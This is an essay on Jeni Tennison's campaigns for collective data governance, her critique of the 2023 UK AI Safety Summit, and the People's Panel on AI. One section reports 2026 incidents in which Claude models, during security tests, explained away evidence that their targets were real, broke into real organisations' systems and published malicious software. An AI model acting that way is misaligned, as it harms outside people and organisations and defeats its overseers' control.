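# Jeni Tennison's critique of the UK AI Safety Summit and her campaigns for public participation in AI governance

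## Tennison's career and her case for collective data governance

Jeni Tennison is a British specialist in data and artificial intelligence (AI) who campaigns for the public to have a say in how companies and governments use both. She founded the campaign group Connected by Data and is a former chief executive of the Open Data Institute (ODI), a non-profit that works with companies and governments to make data more open and trustworthy. In October 2023 Connected by Data helped coordinate an open letter criticising the UK's AI Safety Summit, the intergovernmental meeting on AI risk held at Bletchley Park the following month. The group also ran a People's Panel on AI alongside the summit and campaigned on two UK data bills.

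All three efforts are based on a theory of data governance, which means deciding what data to collect, how to use it and who may have it. Data protection law leaves many of those decisions to the individual who clicks "accept". Tennison thinks this cannot work because the consequences fall on groups, and she wants the people affected to have a joint say.

### From web standards to the Open Data Institute

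Tennison trained as a psychologist and knowledge engineer. According to her Open Data Institute staff profile, *Jeni Tennison*, her PhD at the University of Nottingham was in collaborative ontology development, in which people jointly build formal schemes of concepts that software can reason over. She then worked as an independent consultant on XML, a format for structured documents, and XSLT, a language for transforming them. According to an Open Knowledge Foundation author page from those years, also titled *Jeni Tennison*, she wrote several books on XSLT and was an invited expert on the group that designed its second version.

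Tennison then moved into government work, and she describes herself in *About me* as the technical architect and lead developer behind legislation.gov.uk, the official website of UK law. She joined the ODI as Technical Director in 2012, and became chief executive in 2016 and vice president in 2020, according to Creative Commons' *Jeni Tennison*. From 2011 to 2015 she served on the Technical Architecture Group of the World Wide Web Consortium, the body that sets web standards.

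Her first international role in AI policy was with the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which brings together experts nominated from many countries. GPAI (2021) lists her as co-chair of its Data Governance Working Group, representing the ODI, with Maja Bogataj Jančič of Slovenia's Intellectual Property Institute. GPAI (2022) lists the same pair, but with Tennison representing Connected by Data, and reports projects on data institutions, data justice and privacy-enhancing technologies. She has since left that post and now advises the government whose AI policy she criticises, as chair of the Responsible AI Advisory Panel of the UK's Government Digital Service.

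### The data trust pilots

At the ODI, Tennison led the first large British experiment in governing data through a new kind of institution, the data trust. The idea came out of AI policy. Developers of AI need data, and the organisations that hold it often have commercial or privacy reasons not to share it. Duncan (2023), in *Data protection beyond data rights*, traces the term's prominence to a 2017 report for the UK government by Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti, who used it to mean "proven and trusted frameworks and agreements" for exchanging data. In its AI Sector Deal, an industrial policy, the government then promised to explore data trusts, and it paid the ODI to do so. London Economics' *Independent assessment of the Open Data Institute's work on data trusts* (2019) bases the case for public support on productivity and the development of AI.

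The Open Data Institute (ODI) defined a data trust more tightly, as "a legal structure that provides independent stewardship of data". Trustees accept legally binding duties and decide who may use the data, and for what, in line with the trust's stated purpose. From December 2018 to March 2019, the ODI and its partners examined three possible trusts. The law firm Pinsent Masons described the first as an attempt to make video and audio recorded in the wild more accessible, with the long-term aim of reducing the illegal wildlife trade. The second concerned food waste. The third, in the London borough of Greenwich, looked at data on electric car charging, parking spaces and the energy used by a communal heating system in social housing.

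The ODI reported "huge demand" for data trusts and found them promising where the parties' interests conflict, as they did between academics who had gathered wildlife data and developers who wanted to build products with it. Involve's *Designing decision making processes for data trusts*, a study of how the three trusts might reach decisions, similarly concluded that a trust may be most valuable where there are many providers, many possible uses and real disagreement about them. But these were four-month design exercises, so they did not show how trustees behave when they have to refuse a powerful applicant. The London work ended in recommendations for a future trust, and the wildlife partner was still looking for money to build one.

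Tennison said at the time that people needed to know more about how to monitor, audit and regulate data trusts before trusting them, and that cooperatives, commons or "people-led" trusts might sometimes suit better. The pilots had aimed to get more data shared without losing trust. In her later work, she starts from a problem of power and treats data trusts as only one option among many.

### Connected by Data

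Tennison launched Connected by Data in March 2022. In *Why we're winding up in 2027*, Tennison (2026) recalls drawing up the plans in late 2021, after the pandemic had made health, travel and financial data matter to everyone. She believed that researchers and think tanks had already made the case for joint decisions about data, but that it still needed a campaign to carry it into policy and practice.

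Tennison's launch post, *Connected by data*, set out three things the campaign needed to supply. The first was a story as attractive as "you own your data", a slogan she thinks pushes people to act alone and so diffuses the power they could have together. The second was practical methods, from citizens' juries to surveys that a small firm could afford. The third was legal obligations, because an organisation can hold a citizens' jury and then ignore its conclusions.

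Tennison planned for Connected by Data to last at most three to five years, because she expected the problem it addressed in 2021 to have changed by 2026. It changed within months, when the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 moved the debate to the data behind generative AI and its effects on workers. A Shuttleworth Foundation fellowship funded the group's start, and its turnover reached roughly £400,000. It is due to close in 2027, and by August 2026 its staff were preparing for "ending / regenerating" (Connected by Data, 2026), where "regenerating" covers proposals to reuse the organisation as a host for other people's projects.

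### Why individual consent fails

In *We need a more collective approach to data governance*, Tennison (2022) describes setting up an email account and having to choose which of Google's "smart features" to switch on, which would let Google process data from her email, calendar and elsewhere. She wondered whether the features would be useful, whether Google would use them to target her, and whether they would change how she used email. She also wondered how her choice would affect other people and whether it would further entrench Google's position in the market. Despite her doctorate in AI, she had no idea whether she had chosen rightly. She felt uneasy, and guilty for not having spent longer on the decision.

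Google could answer some of her questions with a clearer notice, but no notice to her would help the people who write to her, whose messages are in her mailbox and who have no say in her settings. The question about the market is even harder, because one account makes no difference to Google's dominance. The effect appears only when millions of people make the same choice, and none of them can assess that effect.

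Her general argument is similar. It begins with individuals, who lack the time and knowledge to judge each request for consent. Companies make this worse with manipulative design and take-it-or-leave-it terms for services that people depend on. In a January 2020 blog post, Tennison had also written that almost everyone keeps the default settings, so the organisation that chooses the defaults in practice makes the decision. "Individual consent is theatre," she concluded. She compared it with "legitimate interests", a provision of European data protection law that lets an organisation process personal data if its reasons outweigh the privacy interests of the people concerned. An organisation must at least weigh those interests to use this provision, but it doesn't have to do so when it relies on consent.

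Even if someone did read and understand everything, their data would still reveal things about others. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, one Facebook user's answers to a quiz exposed the data of friends and family. A DNA test reveals facts about relatives, whom the testing company does not usually inform or ask. Companies also draw conclusions about each customer from the past behaviour of similar people who agreed to share their data, so refusing protects a person less than it seems to.

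For some kinds of data, asking permission is not feasible. Tennison's examples are satellite imagery, CCTV, street-level photography and the Wi-Fi signals that phones give off in public places.

The last step concerns effects on whole groups, and her clearest example is the satnav. In *Developing a Framework for Collective Data Rights*, a report for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, Tennison (2024) describes how navigation software uses aggregate traffic data to send drivers down residential streets. This exposes residents to pollution and danger, but they have no data protection rights over it because those rights belong to "data subjects", the identifiable people whom the data is about, and this data is not about the residents. Each resident's loss may also be too small to sue over and too hard to trace to the software. Biased pricing is also hard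 to detect, because each customer sees only their own quote.

These steps are not equally strong. Uninformed clicking is a practical problem that better tools might ease. In *From Clicks to Consensus*, Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) consider two such tools, a browser setting that refuses tracking everywhere at once and software that predicts each user's preferences. They reject the first partly because users must still inform themselves, and the second because it needs more data about them. But the other steps would apply even to a perfect tool, since it would still express one person's wishes about data that affects many. Kyi and colleagues instead propose "consent assemblies", in which randomly selected people hear evidence and decide for the wider population. The proposal is a speculative design that they have not yet tested.

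Tennison also cites polls. In one, 73% of Americans thought it unjustified for companies to collect personal information to target advertising. In another, only 30% of respondents trusted the government to use data about them ethically. These results are good evidence of discontent, but they do not show that people would prefer a collective decision to a better individual one.

Tennison would keep individual choice but have collective decisions set its limits and defaults. She compares this with food safety, where a cook may choose to lick a bowl of dough containing raw egg, but regulators keep plastic out of everyone's food. In 2020 she proposed that organisations should have to show that their use of data is acceptable to the communities it affects, and to any subgroup it affects differently. They might publish the results of standard surveys, much as British employers publish their gender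 pay gaps. Large organisations, and those that people cannot leave, would have to meet a higher standard.

### Five terms

Tennison, in *Effective Data Governance*, holds that good data governance has five properties:

- **Collective:** it "recognises and considers collective interests in data", beyond the interests of individual data subjects and of the organisations that hold or use the data.
- **Democratic:** it is "ultimately under the control of the people and communities" that it will affect.
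- **Participatory:** those people and communities take part in the process directly.
- **Deliberative:** decisions rest on "thoughtful consideration of evidence and differing points of view", as opposed to gut reactions and group loyalties.
- **Powerful:** it makes an actual difference to how organisations collect, use and share data.

"Collective" and "democratic" are easy to confuse. In *Weeknotes*, dated 29 July 2022, Tennison admits to having used several such terms more or less interchangeably, then distinguishes them. "Collective" is about whose interests count, while "democratic" is about who holds the power to decide. She mentions a council that plans road improvements from a survey of drivers. If the council's engineers also weighed the effects on cyclists, pedestrians and householders, their decision would be collective, even if no member of the public took part. It would be democratic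 only if those affected controlled the outcome. They could do this through elected councillors without attending any meetings, though attending would make the decision participatory.

Tennison accepts that experts could govern data in the collective interest, but objects that their decisions would lack legitimacy and trust. She therefore argues both that someone must consider the interests of groups and that the groups themselves should be in charge. The failures of consent support the first claim but do not by themselves support the second, and most of the serious criticism is of the second.

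### Objections and replies

One objection to collective data governance is that equality, consumer and competition law already protect groups. For the 2024 report, Connected by Data commissioned the law firm AWO to test this claim against three imagined cases in which software harms people without using their personal data.

In the first example, London's Metropolitan Police use anonymised crime statistics to allocate patrols, which leads to more stop-and-search in neighbourhoods they already search heavily. The force must consider equality, but can then lawfully continue. Opponents would have three months to seek judicial review, need at least £20,000 to £30,000, and win no damages.

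Rail passengers facing surge prices would do much better. Competition law lets one passenger claim on behalf of everyone who does not opt out, and the prospect of large damages attracts outside funders. But passengers would struggle to notice the overcharge, since none of them knows what the normal fare should be.

The third case, a social media filter that removes lawful LGBTQ+ posts, falls in between. The Online Safety Act requires impact assessments and lets certain organisations complain to the regulator on a community's behalf, but people who would have wanted to read the posts are unlikely to learn why the filter removed them.

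So the objection is partly right, and Tennison treats the rail case as a model for other fields. She and AWO chose harms that were "unarguably wrong or unjust", so the cases are useful for finding gaps in the law but don't show how often those gaps leave people unprotected.

The exercise also led her to moderate her own demands. She rates three new rights as highly feasible: consultation of affected communities during impact assessments, redress for group harms, and access to information about the systems in use. She gives a low feasibility rating to community control over data, which is the closest to the community consent she had called for in 2020. She notes that all three of her cases would be exempt from a community consent requirement if lawmakers copied the exceptions that data protection law makes to individual consent.

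The legal scholar Asaf Lubin worries that collective rights compete with individual rights and might create "unjust collectives", in which a majority overrides a minority. Tennison answers the first objection by saying that the two kinds of right serve different purposes, since individual rights cannot repair harm to a group and collective rights cannot repair harm to one person. She answers the second by saying that data systems already tend to work best for the majority, and that campaigners want collective rights so that minorities can defend themselves. That explains what campaigners intend, but Lubin is concerned with what happens in practice. Tennison agrees that any law would have to protect minorities within a community, but leaves open how to represent them and who may speak for a community that has no obvious representative body. Indigenous nations, whose data rights are one of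 her models, often have such bodies already, but the residents of a street full of diverted traffic do not.

Consultation can also be for show. Tennison recounts in *Bennett Institute Brown Bag Lunch* that when she presented her ideas at Cambridge in March 2022, the discussion turned to how to stop organisations "participation washing" their activities, and to the complaint that the people who turn up are those with an axe to grind. She includes "powerful" in her list of terms for this reason. She means that organisations should publish how they decided and what they decided, that regulators or campaigners should scrutinise them, and that people should have ways to appeal and seek redress.

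Her organisation's best recent evidence comes from schools. According to Connected by Data's *Annual Report 2025–26* (2026), more than 1,000 students in 23 settings deliberated about generative AI in a project partly funded by the Department for Education, and the results shaped the department's product safety standards of January 2026. A department official confirms this influence in the report. However, the department wanted to listen. Organisations that do not are a harder case for her theory, and for them she relies on legal duties that Parliament would have to create.

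The most searching criticism comes from Himmelreich (2022), whose paper *Against "Democratizing AI"* Tennison discusses in those July 2022 weeknotes. He opposes the call for more people to take part in more decisions about AI, arguing that it meets no real demand for legitimacy, duplicates existing governance, uses resources in ways that lead to injustice, is "morally myopic", and is the wrong response to the injustices that inspire it. He would rather improve the democratic quality of the administrations and executives that already carry out collective decisions. Tennison largely agrees with him. She does not want to put every decision to a referendum, and she grants that participation takes considerable resources and is seldom perfect. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, take a harder line against such scepticism, sorting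 it into eight "traps" and arguing that each rests on a misconception.

She disagrees with him about legitimacy. He holds that if a welfare office treats claimants unjustly, the office is at fault, whether or not it uses software. Tennison replies that data and AI add faults of their own. They allow surveillance on a scale that would be unthinkable if people had to carry it out, and they treat people with unusual lives badly and without compassion. They have also arrived too fast for systems of accountability built around human decisions.

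The point about surveillance is the strongest of the three because it identifies something the technology makes possible. Human officials also force people into ill-fitting categories, so the technology may differ from them only in degree. Slow oversight is a good reason to modernise oversight, which is close to what Himmelreich recommends. None of the three points shows that public participation would solve these problems, and Tennison does not answer his charge of moral myopia. She also argues, on tactical grounds, that a new data system gives people an occasion to demand a say in an institution that would otherwise never offer them one. She admits that she has an interest in the outcome, since she founded an organisation on the idea.

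Tennison and Himmelreich agree more about institutions than the title of his paper suggests. She thinks he is largely right that reformers should strengthen the bodies that already hold data and power before inventing new ones. She still expects some new ones to be necessary, including data trusts, and sees a role for trade unions and large charities that end up looking after their members' data. In her account, statistics offices and credit reference agencies have expertise and stable funding but need to become more open. New trusts and cooperatives can form around a community but, like any start-up, struggle to survive.

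## The October 2023 open letter and the dispute over frontier risk

On 30 October 2023, two days before the AI Safety Summit opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter to Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, that called the summit "a missed opportunity". Connected by Data coordinated the letter with the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions, and the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on privacy and free expression online. Much of what the signatories objected to was deliberate, and the government had already explained why.

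### The scope of the summit

The summit was about "frontier AI", which the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* defined as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day. The government chose to concentrate on two kinds of risk: misuse, such as a model helping someone to mount a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control, in which advanced systems stop acting in line with human values and intentions.

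Officials left misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation to others, but denied wanting to minimise them. They said international bodies were already working on those harms, including the OECD, the Council of Europe and the Global Partnership on AI, where Tennison had co-chaired the data governance group. In Britain, the government was dealing with them through its white paper on AI regulation. It thought frontier models posed new dangers that urgently needed their own international discussion.

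The government wanted that discussion to be small, so it limited the summit to around 100 participants. Other people could contribute through four official events beforehand, run with the Alan Turing Institute, the British Academy, the Royal Society and the trade association techUK. They could also put questions online to the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, and to Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit.

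### The letter

The signatories said the government had marginalised the "communities and workers most affected by AI" and had been selective in involving civil society groups, such as charities, unions and campaign groups. They thought the agenda dwelt on remote "existential risks", meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe caused by AI, when AI was already harming people. They also objected that the corporations building frontier systems were seeking to shape the rules.

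In the full text published by the TUC, the signatories gave examples of people fired by algorithm, unfairly profiled for a loan because of their identity or postcode, or subjected to "authoritarian biometric surveillance" and "discredited predictive policing". They added that a few technology companies were squeezing out artists and small businesses. Most of these harms predate frontier models. Lenders and police forces were using scoring and forecasting software years before ChatGPT, so the government's focus on frontier models excluded such cases almost by definition.

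The signatories argued that tackling present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks", and did not ask Sunak to ignore those risks. They also argued that the communities most exposed to harm should have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table".

Amnesty International, Liberty and Mozilla signed the letter, as did the main American, European and international union federations. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded 'missed opportunity'* also lists the Open Data Institute, Tennison's former employer, and two people who had advised the government on AI: Tabitha Goldstaub, former chair of its AI Council, and Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge. It would have been hard to dismiss these signatories as ignorant of the technology. The International Trade Union Confederation alone represents 191 million workers, although its signature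 is evidence of its leaders' views, not that they consulted the members.

The letter got a great deal of coverage. The campaign's own log, *AI Summit Open Letter media appearances* (2023), lists 49 items in a week, beginning with an exclusive in the Financial Times and including the BBC's evening television news. Several are copies of the same news agency story. But the letter came out two days before the summit, too late to have much effect on the guest list.

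### Tennison's own argument

Adam Cantwell-Corn, the group's senior campaigns and policy officer, was the spokesperson in the press release, not Tennison. In *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, he condemned the "unacceptable domination of AI policy by narrow interests". Tennison posted her own assessment of the summit on social media, including threads on who had been left out and on "marking homework", the common complaint that AI companies check their own safety.

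Tennison set out her position more fully after the summit in *Let's give people power over AI*, an essay for the Joseph Rowntree Foundation written with Tim Davies, her organisation's research and practice director. Tennison and Davies object to the idea of a frontier as such. They think that stories about how new and complex AI is "intentionally disrupt" people's ability to question it. If only developers understand AI, they get to set the terms for its use and regulation, and anyone who resists looks like a Luddite. Tennison and Davies answer that AI has been around for years, in phones, social media feeds and job application portals, and that people can already say what is good and bad about it. They conclude that the people affected by a technology, not its vendors, should have the moral authority to make ethical decisions about it.

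"Intentionally" is the weakest word in this argument, because Tennison and Davies give no evidence of intent. They don't need any, since the effect would be the same if developers sincerely believed their claims. Everyday experience also has limits, since someone who uses a job portal learns a good deal about automated hiring but very little about whether a model could help make a pathogen. But how much of that danger to accept is still a question of values, on which engineers have no special authority.

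Tennison and Davies prefer local discussions in workplaces, schools and hospitals to "shallow but broad" global participation, because the details of each use matter. This approach suits a school choosing a chatbot, but it is less clear how it would work for a model whose failures could affect people in many countries at once.

Tennison also explored what a different summit might discuss. Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2023) announced that she and her colleague Gavin Freeguard would run a workshop on 31 October at the AI and Society Forum, a participant-led conference alongside the AI Fringe, the public events around the summit. Freeguard's *What would an alternative AI Summit look like?* describes the 45-minute session, which started from 12 "governance challenges" that a House of Commons committee had identified, ranging from bias and privacy to jobs and existential risk. The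 organisers had added four more, including democracy and "people power". Participants thought the list focused too much on things and too little on people, so they added to it and then voted.

All five winning themes came from the additions: people power, equity, democracy, regulatory capture and economic growth. Each group then planned a summit, starting with the headline it wanted. The people power group discussed citizens' juries and cooperatives. The equity group wanted computing power to become a basic utility and said that Five Guys was a great burger chain but "not a great way to run the world". The democracy group proposed a treaty and a sort of "NATO for AI".

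The participants did not choose existential risk, but they did not choose bias, privacy or jobs either. Most of the themes they chose concern who has power over AI, which is closer to Tennison's theory of collective data governance than to the letter's list of harms. They had opted to attend a civil society event, so their vote is weak evidence of what the wider public would put first.

### Who was in the room

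Some civil society groups did attend the summit. Twelve of the organisations and individuals who attended, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League and the AI Now Institute, issued a joint statement. AI Now, which had also signed the open letter, published the statement as *As leaders look to international dialogues*. A representative of Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded by large technology companies, reports in *UK AI Safety Summit* that they chaired the roundtable on what national policymakers should do.

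But the attendees' statement largely supports the letter. The statement's signatories wrote that the government had invited only "a small subset" of civil society, and that they could not stand in for the diverse communities AI affects. The signatories were research institutes, advocacy groups and academics, and none was a trade union.

The UK government replied that it had consulted far more widely than the guest list suggests. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), its summary of the preparations, lists 24 events and hundreds of participants, who raised deepfakes, job losses and discrimination as well as frontier risks. The partners it named were learned societies, industry groups, the Turing Institute and the national standards body, with no unions or community organisations. The government had also set out its two categories of risk in the same paper that announced the four official events, so people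 at those events could comment on the focus but not choose it.

The complaint about who was invited is the strongest of the letter's three. A small meeting helps when governments as far apart as the United States and China are trying to agree on a text, but Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* put attendance at about 150, 50% more than the government had planned. A few seats for unions would not obviously have ruined the discussion.

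### Did remote risks crowd out present ones?

The complaint about the agenda is only partly fair. Misuse was half of the government's focus, and an AI-assisted cyber attack is neither existential nor especially remote. Sunak said that existential risk was not something to be "losing sleep over right now", and justified attention to it by how serious the consequences would be. On the first day, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. The Declaration began by recognising many existing uses and harms of AI before turning to the frontier, as Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* acknowledged after the summit.

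But the government's division of labour worked only if somebody else was dealing with present harms. The civil society attendees wanted governments to enforce existing law, give regulators new powers and make companies legally liable when things go wrong. Sunak had said a few days earlier that the UK would not rush to regulate, asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Three years later, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the government was still putting an international agreement ahead of a dedicated AI law.

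Some critics also claimed that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in the UK and the rest in the United States. Participants outside the control group each saw five news headlines with short introductions. Depending on their group, the headlines were about AI as an existential threat, its immediate harms or its benefits. All participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

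The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not lower ratings of its capacity to cause immediate harm, which also rose in the first experiment, by 0.18 points. Only one result supported the critics. In the second experiment, readers of existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of tests, this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (adjusted P = 0.051), and there was no such drop in the third and largest experiment.

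This is good evidence about individual readers, but the letter was about a government's agenda. People can worry about two things at once, whereas time spent on loss of control at a two-day summit leaves less for predictive policing. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

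The available evidence about institutions, which is mostly American, gives the critics little support. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued on the same day as the letter, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement as well as frontier safety. In August 2023, months after extinction risk became front-page news, the Ford Foundation granted the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, up from $0.57 million over five years in 2021. On the summit's opening day, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. Attention to present harms therefore survived, though this evidence cannot show how much more or less there would have been without the alarm about extinction.

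*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, accepts that discussion of existential risk can cause some distraction when it is very abstract, concerns only systems that do not exist, and explicitly plays down current harms. The summit's scope doesn't fit that description well, because it covered misuse of near-term models and the government expressly said that other harms mattered.

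### Company influence

The complaint that companies were shaping the rules is harder to test. Scientific American pointed out that "frontier AI" echoed the name of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body. The government said its definition drew on how both civil society and companies used the term. The Next Web (2023) reported that the guests included OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. It also quoted the founder of a healthcare start-up who feared that big technology companies would dominate.

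People on opposite sides of the argument about extinction shared this worry. Digitimes reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused rivals of playing up existential risk to achieve "regulatory capture", in which firms control the rules that are supposed to restrain them. Connor Leahy, whose company Conjecture works on AI safety, also warned that powerful companies were capturing the summit's agenda. So someone can accept the letter's point about corporate power without accepting its view of which risks are remote.

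Shared vocabulary and good seats show that companies had an opportunity to influence the summit, but not that they succeeded. Sunak agreed with the critics that developers shouldn't be the only people testing their own models. His remedy was to build public expertise, and he had put £100 million into a government taskforce that became the UK AI Safety Institute. The critics also wanted the government to have the power to order changes to a model, because without it the company would still make the final decision.

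### From Bletchley to the Manchester Compact

Later summits admitted more people. Participants at the Paris summit in February 2025 came from over 100 countries and included civil society representatives, and the New Delhi summit in February 2026 added a large public exhibition. These changes met part of the complaint about closed doors, although visiting an exhibition does not give people a say in what governments agree.

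The institute, however, came to put security ahead of present harms, as the signatories had feared. In 2023 the government had said that the institute would examine "social harms like bias and disinformation" along with cyber and biological risks. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

Events in 2026 cast doubt on the description of frontier risks as "remote". In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the AI company Anthropic described four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a faulty set-up left them connected. Anthropic found that the models explained away evidence that their targets were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.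 In the most serious case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended limits in nine of the AI Security Institute's 43 test runs, affecting real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately switched on internet access for these runs.

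None of this was close to an existential catastrophe. In the four incidents it assessed in September, Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and no goals beyond the assigned exercise, and the models were running without the safeguards that protect its released products. But frontier models did unauthorised damage to outsiders, a mild version of both the misuse and the loss of control that the government had put on the agenda in 2023. After these incidents, it is no longer reasonable to call frontier risks in general remote. The risk of extinction might still be remote, but the government's advisers have become more worried about that too. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a November letter in which the institute's leaders told the prime minister that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend.

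That also limits the claim that work on present harms lays the foundations for managing future ones. Liability, incident reporting and independent inspection would help with both, and would have been useful to the people whose systems the models entered. But laws against biased lending would not provide the missing technical methods. The incidents do support the signatories' distrust of self-assessment. In July Anthropic described three of the break-ins as closer to operational failures, but by September it had decided that the models were misaligned. It has since agreed to an independent investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models.

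The British government now treats loss of control as urgent. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Andy Burnham, the current prime minister, proposes a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. It has four guardrails:

- AI follows human intentions, and people can spot a failure and intervene.
- Developers share their knowledge of the risks with governments and the public, and report incidents promptly.
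- Outside specialists can verify that companies have those risks under control.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good ends, such as science and medicine, and that malicious users cannot get hold of it.

Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) warns that the plan needs the support of the United States and China. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported in October that the government was struggling to agree internally on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. Much the same question divided the government from the letter's signatories in 2023.

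The Compact would partly address the complaint about company influence, because outside experts would check developers' work. It would do much less for the public. People would receive information and, ideally, feel confident, but governments would make the decisions. Burnham says that "elected governments serving the public" must shape AI's future. In Tennison's terms, that could be democratic, since voters can remove those governments, but it would not be participatory. His announcement contains no citizens' assembly, public consultation or seat for civil society. The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami, so there is still time to add one.

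## The People's Panel on AI

The open letter demanded a say for the people most affected by AI. In the week of the summit, Connected by Data brought 11 members of the public to London for four days and asked them what governments, companies and researchers should do about AI. This tested whether people with no technical background could contribute much, which sceptics doubt because the subject is complicated and changes fast.

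### Choosing the panel

The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that selects people by lottery, sent details of the panel to an opt-in list of potential participants. According to Tennison's colleague Tim Davies, in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 1*, more than 490 people expressed interest. The foundation drew 12 at random, balancing the group by characteristics such as gender, age, ethnicity and experience of AI. The 12 were aged 22 to 70 and came from towns and rural areas across England. The 11 who took part in London included carers, civil servants and a retired engineer.

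Hopkins Van Mil, a company that runs public deliberations, facilitated the sessions. The project took six weeks from design to delivery, according to Connected by Data. The Mozilla Foundation was the main funder, and the Kavli Centre for Ethics, Science, and the Public and the Accelerate Programme for Scientific Discovery also contributed funding. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, paid for an independent evaluation.

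### Four days in London

The panel first met on Zoom the week before the summit. When the facilitators asked members to describe how they felt about AI in one word, the answers included "frightened", "nervous" and "trepidation", but also "curious", "intrigued" and "potential".

On Tuesday 31 October, members travelled to London and began with AI they already knew, such as smart speakers, facial recognition and social media. They then went to the British Library to hear AI Fringe speakers, including Nick Clegg of Meta. Abeba Birhane of the Mozilla Foundation supported the day's final discussion. Davies reports in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 2* that by then members were asking whether companies should change the default settings for smart-speaker recordings.

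On Wednesday the panel members tried generative AI tools. ChatGPT named Boris Johnson as prime minister because its training data ended in January 2022, and many were surprised that it had no live information. They also talked with scientists who use AI in health, education and work. One member concluded that a medical system learns from existing data, so where there is none "it can't be better than an existing doctor". At a Fringe session on public voice, panel members asked whether the debate should start from what is good for society, not from the technology. They spent part of the evening drafting questions of that kind, such as how people want to work and travel.

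Thursday's sessions were about who should govern AI. Members watched recordings of the summit's closing session from the day before, then questioned four experts, one of them a civil servant from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (Connected by Data, 2023) describes the day's last exercise, a "postcard" from a 2028 in which AI has gone well. Members imagined advances in cancer research, better crop yields and less time in front of screens.

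On Friday morning the panel wrote its recommendations, and in the afternoon it presented them to an audience that included people from Google, Mozilla and the trade association techUK. Davies (2023), in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*, lists all seven:

1. A global governing body for AI that brings together citizens, impartial experts and governments, including those of the global south.
2. A British system of AI governance with citizens "at the heart of decision making".
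3. Efforts to raise awareness of AI's risks and opportunities in schools, homes, workplaces and communities.
4. A safe transition to working alongside AI, with training that employers might help to fund through a dedicated tax.
5. A continued national conversation on AI, which would include keeping the panel going.
6. Inclusive collaboration on a vision of life in which AI enhances and balances human needs.
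7. Transparency at all times, for example through a "black box flight recorder" for AI models that investigators could open when things go wrong.

The first of these is a demand about international AI governance that goes further than the Bletchley Declaration, which created no governing body. Under the second, expert roundtables would supply evidence and then work with government and citizens on decisions, but the panel did not say who would have the final say if ministers and citizens disagreed.

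Members also reviewed the summit and the Fringe. Like the letter's signatories, they wanted to hear more about current harms and the power of technologists. But they also wanted to hear more about practical safety systems in case AI became a weapon of mass destruction, the kind of risk the government had put on its agenda.

### From fear to hope

Tennison and Davies say that members felt mainly fear at the start and grew more hopeful during the week. They think learning what AI could not do made it seem "less magical, and more of a tool". They also attribute the change to the agency members had in working on recommendations that other people would hear.

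The change was probably real for some members, though less uniform than this account suggests. The words they chose on Zoom were already mixed. One facilitator said that "a number of participants" left with fewer fears, while one member was "still on the fence" after the second day, with different hopes and concerns from before. Without a comparison group, it is also impossible to tell whether members changed because they learned about AI's limits or because they spent four days with attentive experts. Hope that depends on those limits may not last, since chatbots can now search the web and the discovery that most surprised the panel in 2023 would no longer be reassuring.

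### How much can 11 people show?

The panel showed that a varied group could follow the debate and agree on a coherent set of proposals within a week. Henrietta Hopkins, who led the facilitation, had feared that six weeks was too little time to prepare properly, but afterwards said she had kept to all the principles of deliberation. She was judging her own work, but readers can assess the recommendations for themselves.

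It is less certain whether members added anything new. In a chapter that Connected by Data edited, the AI Fringe report on the week credits them with insights that would "otherwise be absent" from the debate. Antony Walker, techUK's deputy chief executive, was enthusiastic but said some of their points were already part of the debate. He thought the crucial point was the need to involve people.

The independent evaluator called the project "highly ambitious" and said it was "really pushing the boundaries of public deliberation". The evaluator said this on the Thursday, before the panel had drafted its recommendations, so the comment is about the process and not the results. Part of the evaluator's job was to help the organisers adjust as they went along, so the evaluator was not a detached observer. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which paid for the evaluation, had a seat on the project's advisory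 group.

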